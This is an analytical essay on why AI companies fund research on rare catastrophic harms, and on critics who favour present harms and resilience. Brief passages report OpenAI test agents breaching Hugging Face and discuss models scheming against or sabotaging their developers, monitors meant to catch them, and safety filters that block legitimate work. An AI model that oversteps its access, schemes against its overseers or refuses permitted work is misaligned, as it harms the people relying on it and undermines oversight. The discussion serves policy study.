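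Safeguards used against both catastrophes and everyday misuse can also block legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's checks to sometimes interrupt such work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It is opening the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepts that the limits will keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks are increasing. A false alarm in a weapons filter might delay a biologist's work by an afternoon, while one in a cyber filter could leave a flaw open for an ordinary thief to use.

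## The case for research on rare, severe harms

Safeguards against catastrophes cost money and get in the way of legitimate work, and a company may never learn whether they stopped anything. Supporters give six main reasons for using them anyway. The oldest reason comes from economists and lawyers who were thinking about floods, asteroids and climate change years before AI companies had teams working on catastrophic risks.

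### Expected harm

As a hypothetical example, if AI created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected harm would be 0.1 deaths a year, or one per decade.

The case for research also depends on how much it lowers the chance of harm. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, and using that figure gives the following rough values for a research programme.

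| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Value if research cuts the chance by 10% | Value if research cuts it by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100 million a year | $10 million a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $1 million a year | $100,000 a year |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $100,000 a year | $10,000 a year |

The catastrophe is the same in every row, but a programme that costs $50 million a year is worth the money in only one of the six cases. OpenAI's promise to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their magnitude uses a loose version of this argument, because magnitude is only part of the calculation.

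Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued for this approach in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, reports that Posner used cost-benefit analysis to assess asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and concluded that all four deserved more attention than they were getting.

The yearly cost of preventing a rare disaster has to be compared with the expected yearly loss, not with the loss from the whole disaster. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, as Posner (2006) points out in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. Warning systems and public education would probably cost less than the losses they prevented. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost too much. Small yearly chances also add up. The flood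 that struck New Orleans in 2005 had an estimated chance of 0.33 percent a year, which Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, converts to almost 10 percent over thirty years.

Engineers had some basis for the New Orleans estimate, but Posner had much less for his estimate of the risk from particle accelerators. The fear was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that could consume the Earth. A student columnist at The Harvard Crimson cited a figure from Posner's book of 600 expected deaths over a decade. In a world of six billion people, that implies odds of roughly 1 in 10 million. The columnist asked Harvard's experimental physicists about the estimate, and they all rejected it. If they were right, the expected harm was zero, and any money spent on preventing it would have been wasted.

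But a very low probability isn't always reassuring either. Some physicists had argued that evidence from astronomy put a low enough upper limit on the strangelet risk to settle the matter. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2002) replied that the limit was not enough once multiplied by the size of the loss. A stronger case for safety needed theoretical reasons to think that the disaster could not happen. Tests of AI models have the same limitation, since passing a series of tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

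The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this reasoning to the chance that AI causes human extinction. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In the simplest version of the model, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on everything else is

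effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

The first number means that raising safety spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by 0.01 percent, which Jones considers a cautious guess. The second is a 1 percent chance of extinction. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

The recommended spending is far higher in Jones's full model. If the risk is 1 percent over ten years and spending could remove half of it, the model's result is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. The figure drops to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if it is 0.1 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. At 0.1 percent, it buys only about 30 cents' worth, and every later dollar buys less.

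Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Nobody has measured the risk or the effectiveness of the spending, so the average mostly reflects the ranges Jones chose for them, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk.

### Fat tails and precaution

People can also misjudge how quickly the odds of a harm fall as its size grows. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that standard analyses make the odds of unprecedented disasters fall much too fast.

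The tail of a probability distribution is its far end, where the extreme outcomes are. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve of people's heights, extremes soon become so rare that an analyst can ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, they are unlikely but not negligible. In a lecture titled *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared two curves for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 15 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. For 10°C or more, the thin-tailed curve gives a chance of 7 in 10 million, while the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 percent, which is 20,000 times as high. Evidence about moderate warming would do little to show which curve is right.

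Weitzman thought that fat tails naturally result from learning from a short record. An analyst can learn a lot about ordinary outcomes from past observations, but very little about extreme ones. An analyst who doesn't know how widely outcomes can vary has to average over many possible spreads, and the wider ones make disasters more likely. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that the expected loss can then grow without limit unless the analyst caps how bad a catastrophe could be, and the answer depends largely on the cap chosen. In one of Weitzman's examples, which puts a high value on the survival of civilisation, a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up about 83 percent of consumption to avoid it.

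Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen nightmare scenarios, but felt that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change. Anyone who applies the theorem to AI goes further than Weitzman did in 2009.

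The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) made a similar recommendation with less mathematics in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argued that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a very large loss matters even at low odds. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. Both claims seem just as true of an executive who has to choose between a launch date and another month of tests.

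Sunstein's remaining argument is more contentious. It relies on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Precaution under uncertainty can't rest on the multiplication Posner starts with, because the probability is unknown.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, a clever person can use the argument to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands a pedestrian's wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if the pedestrian refuses. The pedestrian puts the chance that the threat is real at one in a billion. That still makes 1,000 expected deaths, so a pedestrian who wants to minimize expected deaths should hand over the wallet. If the pedestrian lowers the estimate, the stranger can threaten more people.

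Weitzman's critics made a similar complaint. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* argues that anyone who applied his analysis to daily life would never get out of bed, for fear of slipping in the shower. The article also quotes a warning that biology and technology may be even more uncertain than the climate, so people who accepted Weitzman's theorem would face an "infinity of infinitely bad outcomes".

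One reply is that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley respond to longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. A prominent longtermist argument is based on the enormous number of people who would never live if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", because it would also require extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. They therefore calculate the costs and benefits for present-day Americans, using the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety.

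"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, considers a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least five billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for the delay. Under the assumptions they find most reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

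This is a good answer to the mugger, because by the same arithmetic a danger with odds of 1 in 10 million would justify doing almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley put an American's chance of dying in one of these three catastrophes within a decade at about 1 percent, or ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. But the answer depends on their estimates. To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit today's evidence, and claim that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a low bar, as they say, but they haven't shown that the package meets it. The calculation also covers all three dangers together, so it can't show that the AI part is worth its cost.

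Weitzman raised the objection too, and asked whether the theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Weitzman admitted not knowing how much caution it justified, but refused to treat a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero, and instead asked, case by case, whether existing knowledge limits the worst outcome. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact very low. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, which is a reason to doubt that a genetically modified crop will overrun wild plants. Weitzman saw no comparable limit for climate change. AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids on this test, because there is no long record of powerful AI systems from which to estimate the risk.

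The companies use a more practical filter. OpenAI requires a causal path to the harm, which would exclude the mugger, who offers none. Google DeepMind works on dangers where it can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and defers more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence. These criteria would also exclude a real danger that nobody can yet describe.

Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* supports spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, but it objects to unlimited precaution because precautions have dangers of their own. Trying to be cautious about everything would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". A company that blocks too many biology questions might prevent a weapon, but it might also delay a vaccine, and it should weigh both possibilities. An uncertain estimate of the risk is therefore a better reason to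 pay slightly more to run a filter than to abandon a model altogether.

### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Technology companies usually make products safer by releasing them and fixing what goes wrong. Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's first head of Preparedness, credited this method with much of the company's understanding of safety. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum that carefully releasing successively more powerful systems let the company learn from the misuse it observed. He promised to forecast catastrophic risks so that OpenAI could develop protections ahead of time, though he did not say that learning from releases fails for catastrophes. His team would also look for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet thought to track.

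In a footnote to its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that it learns about existing risks from past releases but may also need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long account of Google DeepMind's plans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) For most risks, they favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then adding protections that fit those problems. They warn that early rules often backfire, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying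 less safe.

They reject the strategy for harms large enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole, because waiting to observe even one would be unacceptable. Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists couldn't test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by calculation.

The argument depends on a catastrophe coming without smaller failures to learn from. That is plausible for an engineered pathogen, which might work the first time someone releases it, but less convincing for loss of control. The breach of Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI changed its training and monitoring afterwards. Shah and colleagues also expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually, and they count on this to test their methods as models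 get better. Experience with weaker models still guides much of the work, though they don't propose waiting for a disaster.

Acting early also has a drawback, which Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A precaution based on little evidence is more likely to do harm, and researchers may spend years on a protection that turns out to be impractical or unnecessary.

### Building safeguards takes time

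Even a company that could count on a warning might not have time to act on it. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of *Catastrophe*, Posner took modest comfort in thinking that the worst dangers were several decades away, which left time to prepare. AI companies expect to have much less time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that AI systems will then speed up the research that produces their successors. Each advance could be small, but advances could come so quickly that developers have very little time to notice a problem and react. Shah and colleagues therefore prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models.

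OpenAI's framework commits the company to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tries to predict dangerous abilities. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) says the team studies whether models can design bioweapons or run massive cyberattacks and, if not, when they might be able to.

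Recent history supports the worry. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no model with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework again before it had one. Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity less than seventeen months later, apparently before the updated framework was ready. Safeguards have also taken a long time to develop. Anthropic went through more than one generation of weapons classifiers before it had one that rarely blocked ordinary users and held up well against human attackers.

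An early start helps only if researchers prepare for the right thing. Shah and colleagues concede that safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how a dangerous capability will arise. AI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the safety research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates for now, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and assembling data, but they don't predict what will happen in the longer term. If AI eventually speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, a head start will be less useful.

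### Only the developer has the model

Outsiders can test a released model, but by then its users can misuse it. Before release, the developer decides who may study it. To estimate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best available tools. Ordinary customers never get this kind of access. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical threshold, when the public may not know the model exists.

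Heaton's account shows that much of this work depends on being inside the company. The Frontier Red Team builds isolated environments for dangerous tests and works with experts in each field and with national security officials. Its members also work out what would count as a dangerous model.

Outsiders can also examine a model if the company gives them access. OpenAI promises to work with outside testers when it thinks a model needs deeper examination and such testing is "available and feasible". A company's access to its own models also doesn't guarantee that its reasoning about them is sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against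 its developers.

The reviewers found little support for some important premises, including the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company labelled its evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples. The headline claim was also too broad, since it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covered only scheming. The reviewers could find these gaps by reading the argument carefully. The company is in the best position to produce the evidence, but outsiders may be better at judging what it proves.

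### Who would bear the harm

A company that sells a dangerous model would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. In the invented example from earlier, a million deaths at $10 million each are a loss of $10 trillion. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it, its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A purely selfish company would therefore take into account only a twentieth of the expected harm. A product team has even less reason to care, since it will probably have moved on to other products before anything happens.

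Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Jones refers to the "huge externalities" of what AI companies do, and thinks the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without government intervention. Supporters of catastrophe research see this as a reason for AI companies to employ someone specifically to worry about harm to the public.

The argument is stronger as a reason for somebody to fund prevention than as evidence that the company will. The researchers' budget comes from executives with the same incentives as everyone else, and Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends liability, regulation and risk-based taxes to bring danger down to an efficient level, with insurance for losses that victims are unlikely to be compensated for. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay $10 trillion in damages, so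 liability makes it account for only part of the harm. Regulation doesn't depend on what a company can pay, but current laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own plans. Research inside the company can therefore only partly make up for its weak incentives to prevent catastrophes.

### What other companies copy

One company's safeguards cover only its own models unless other companies adopt them. Supporters hope other companies will, and some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI's framework notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria for deciding which risks to track. Shah and colleagues hope that publishing Google DeepMind's approach will help build agreement on standards across the industry.

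These examples are mostly documents and procedures, which are easy to copy. An expensive filter might spread more slowly. Companies can also lower their standards in response to one another. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are serious, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence OpenAI's standards.

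### Misuse or misalignment

A dispute among people who already agreed that preventing catastrophes deserves the effort also centered on how far safeguards spread. It began in 2025 under a hiring post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team wanted specialists to build the classifiers and probes that check every exchange with its Opus models for help with weapons.

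One commenter thought most qualified applicants could do something better, such as working on misalignment, because they considered misuse the smaller danger and closer to being solved with few resources. Filters on a company's own service also don't prevent misuse of stolen models or of models that anyone can download, which the commenter put 6 to 12 months behind the best ones. Most of the remaining misuse would go through other companies' services, where Anthropic's filters probably wouldn't help, while research on misalignment might make several companies' models safer.

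This objection has force, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose misuse makes up 30 percent of the catastrophic risk from AI, half of that misuse risk comes through AI companies' own services, and a quarter of that half comes through Anthropic's. Perfect safeguards at Anthropic would then remove just under 4 percent of the total risk. Even that is optimistic, because attackers blocked by Anthropic can try another company. If the other companies copied the safeguards well enough to remove half of the risk from their own services, the total reduction would rise to about 9 percent.

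The head of Safeguards fully endorsed work on alignment and replied that good safeguards at Anthropic can encourage other companies to improve theirs. As an example, they said that what Anthropic did had "meaningfully influenced" them when they worked at Google DeepMind. They also said that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its methods. Anthropic published a paper on its improved classifiers in 2026, though other companies won't necessarily pay to run them.

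If downloadable models are 6 to 12 months behind the best models, a filter on the best ones could delay an attacker by about that long, so the commenter's point about them is also less decisive than it first appears. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to strengthen society's defences in the meantime, for example by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. A delay of several months could be valuable, but only if people use it for work like this.

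Another participant thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and the politics of getting protections adopted, might also help with misalignment. Google DeepMind's plans give this some support. Shah and colleagues want to stop malicious users by monitoring what a model does, including its internal activity, and by limiting access. They would also use monitoring and access limits to contain a misaligned model, which they treat like an employee who might be a spy. However, they say defences against bad people and bad AI systems differ significantly. For example, a filter trained to recognise questions about nerve agents won't necessarily detect a model quietly sabotaging its developer's code.

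The participant who made this case was unsure how much would carry over, but thought more would if someone on the Safeguards team made that an explicit aim. The participant advised people mainly concerned about misalignment to default to Anthropic's alignment science team or other work aimed directly at that problem.

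## The objection that present harms should come first

The people in that dispute agreed that preventing catastrophes was worth the effort, but argued about which kind to work on. Other critics think AI companies should first address the harm their products are already doing to people.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has worried too much about possible future catastrophes and too little about harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers say someone used it to steal Mexican government data.

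Khlaaf seems to have been responding to the February 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which she saw as a sign that the company was "open for business". The AI Now Institute's *Press* page summarises her comments in WIRED in November 2026, where she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She also pointed to risk assessment, an existing field with rigorous standards and methods. Someone trained in those methods would presumably want evidence of how a system fails, and there is far more such evidence for fraud than for extinction.

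Anthropic replies that its scaling policy is only one part of its safety work and that it deals with other harms elsewhere. When it announced an earlier version of the scaling policy, it listed some of what its Usage Policy forbids, including fraud, spreading misinformation and inciting violence. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* describes a broader framework for assessing many types of harm and managing them proportionately.

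So the absence of fraud from the scaling policy doesn't show that Anthropic neglects it, but nobody can tell from a list of documents how much work goes into each one. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Khlaaf could reasonably ask for the same on fraud and chatbot errors.

Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broader complaint in *Who Is AI Risk For?* Writing in September 2026, after two weeks in which the leaders of top AI companies had warned about runaway systems and even human extinction, they asked what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They argue that companies present risk as an objective property of a model, although somebody had to choose which risks to name and measure. They add that treating risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over accountability and remedies for the people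 harmed. OpenAI's handling of persuasion fits this description fairly well, since its criteria exclude risks that are too hard to measure.

### When small harms add up

A harm that is small for each person can be very large in total. If AI-written scams cost 400 million people $500 each over ten years, the losses would come to $200 billion, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The scams would probably still fall outside the framework, because it also requires the harm to be sudden or irreparable.

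Mental-health crises are a more serious example. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were presumably in crisis before they opened it, and it may have helped some of them. Comparing this harm with a catastrophe would require knowing how often a conversation makes things worse.

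Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's answers caused one death for every 100,000 weeks in which a user showed signs of suicidal intent. With 1.2 million such users every week, that would be about 620 deaths a year. The hypothetical catastrophe from earlier, with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, had an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, so the everyday harm would be about six times as large. If the rate were one death per million such weeks, the everyday toll would be about 60 a year, less than the catastrophe's. Which harm should come first therefore depends on a rate that nobody seems to have published.

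A company could reply that it can learn from the first cases, as it can with scams. Each death is irreversible, but OpenAI can change how ChatGPT responds and so prevent later deaths.

Harm can be corrected only if someone notices what is causing it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the crash to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. A chatbot that gradually makes lonely people more dependent on it would be more like a social media feed, so the damage might go uncorrected for years even if it could be corrected in principle.

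A company deciding where to put its next researcher needs to know how much harm that person could prevent in each job, as well as how large each harm is in total. If 500 people already worked on crisis conversations and five on pathogens, the next hire might do more good on pathogens even if the everyday harm were larger. A company's next hire could instead do more good on crisis conversations, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

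### Decisive and accumulative risk

Adding up harms one by one assumes that they don't make each other worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers what might happen if they did. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. People usually picture what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes a collapse that people can't reverse.

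Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this could happen. A small disturbance, such as an error in one AI system, spreads to other systems that rely on the first one's output. The errors grow as they pass from system to system or feed back into the first one. Eventually the network reaches a tipping point, where a shock that it could once have absorbed breaks it. Climate change has a similar structure, since emissions that are minor individually may add up to a major effect.

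The paper illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content is so convincing that people can't trust documents or even messages from friends. Attackers target power grids with networks of hijacked household devices, and constant surveillance makes people afraid to speak freely. A healthy society might survive any one of these problems, but here each makes the others harder to deal with.

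Job losses and mass surveillance are a harder problem for AI companies than scams, because none of their programmes covers these harms well. The harms are too gradual for a team that looks for sudden disasters. Lawful customers cause most of them, so a team that closes scammers' accounts can't do much. No single company causes all of the harm, and OpenAI's requirement of a specific causal path to severe harm would probably exclude most of it.

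But it is also hard to say what a company should test for, because Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds are. A thought experiment can't show how likely the collapse is, and societies often recover from one shock before the next arrives, which Kasirzadeh's model allows for. The 2040 scenario also includes bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure, which catastrophe teams already work on. The distinction is a good reason to study how harms interact, but a weaker reason to stop studying pathogens, which could be one of the shocks that a weakened society fails to absorb.

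Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar shift of attention, but they think Kasirzadeh still relies too heavily on attackers. They worry instead about ordinary people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests under capitalism. They also doubt that the result would be existential, though they consider it extremely serious.

### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses and institutions are slow to reorganise around a new tool, and they expect people to stay in control of AI. If they are right, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the loss of social trust matter far more than the catastrophes that AI companies study.

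They also think that protections inside a model shouldn't be the main defence against misuse. A phishing attack might involve searching social media for personal details, choosing targets and writing each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and a model that receives only the last request can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for theft. Making the model strict enough to refuse would make it useless to honest businesses. They think the better defences act later in the attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would put the barriers where people buy and screen materials. They aren't against training models to refuse, which they say makes misuse harder for casual attackers.

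Phishing is a favourable example for this argument because almost everyone who wants a persuasive email has an innocent reason, whereas few people have an innocent reason to want complete instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers rarely refuse ordinary requests and have resisted nearly all attacks in testing. That counts against the idea, at least for weapons, that protections in or around a model must be either too strict or too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger case in cybersecurity, where a hospital's defender and its attacker may send identical requests.

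Another part of the essay fits poorly with recent events. Narayanan and Kapoor expected most risk to come from deploying AI rather than developing it, and thought a system would have to work well in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. But OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test, before there was any product to deploy. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might also have stopped them, so the breach doesn't refute the case for protecting the targets, but it suggests that the developer also has to monitor what its systems do during testing.

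Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, whatever the source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means trying to keep most people from getting powerful AI. Nonproliferation depends on a few barriers holding, so a leaked model or a cheaper way to train one could defeat it all at once.

By 2026 some people who make this objection had conceded more to the other side. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published that May, agrees that AI poses misuse risks and points out that attackers can use AI without waiting for slow-moving organisations to adopt it. It says AI might again give cyberattackers the advantage for a time, which would put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

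They take some comfort from history. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders eventually benefited because they had better access to their own systems, but only after a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, while the commenter on Anthropic's hiring post suggested 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, a company's safeguards mostly give people time to build other defences.

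Their essay is less clear about what an AI company should do differently. Governments, software makers and laboratory suppliers would have to take most of the measures it recommends. An AI company wouldn't make DNA suppliers more careful by reassigning its researchers on weapons risks. It could pay for some outside defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe OpenAI's cybersecurity grants as important but insufficient. They also admit that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. A filter inside the company is worth more if nobody else has built the outside defences yet.

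People can also support resilience without thinking that catastrophes are unlikely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that widely available AI could eventually help people cause thousands or even millions of deaths, but still thinks that strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and prefers resilience.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) defends the "normal technology" view unless some future development breaks the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation called STABL that will look for early signs of such a break. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment and makes resilience, the most neglected, central. Their argument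 is about the balance among these defences, and it is compatible with the research companies are doing.

### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Critics often go further and claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI. The second is that those effects distract people from harms AI is causing today. Both steps need evidence. Investment in AI did rise, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and that the rush to build more AI then made people worry about where it would lead. The second step is more plausible in one case, where technology executives oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation.

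Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how capable AI was of causing outcomes such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second, they asked how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they asked all three questions.

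In both studies that used a five-point scale, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point. If the distraction claim were right, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first study to measure it | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
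| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the first change, the rise of 0.18, is statistically significant after a correction for the many effects that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it didn't reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. In that study, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

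This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about companies. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an engineer who spends the week on a weapons filter can't also spend it on crisis conversations. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while a company's priorities form over years under pressure from investors, regulators and its own staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, takes a similar view. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

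In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They identified 1,178 of these as work on safety or reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and everyday failures, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

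Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers matched, or 67 of 1,527 when joint papers are divided among the institutions involved. Eight were about misinformation, nine about medicine and six about the effects of AI on behaviour, a category that also included some technical training problems. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

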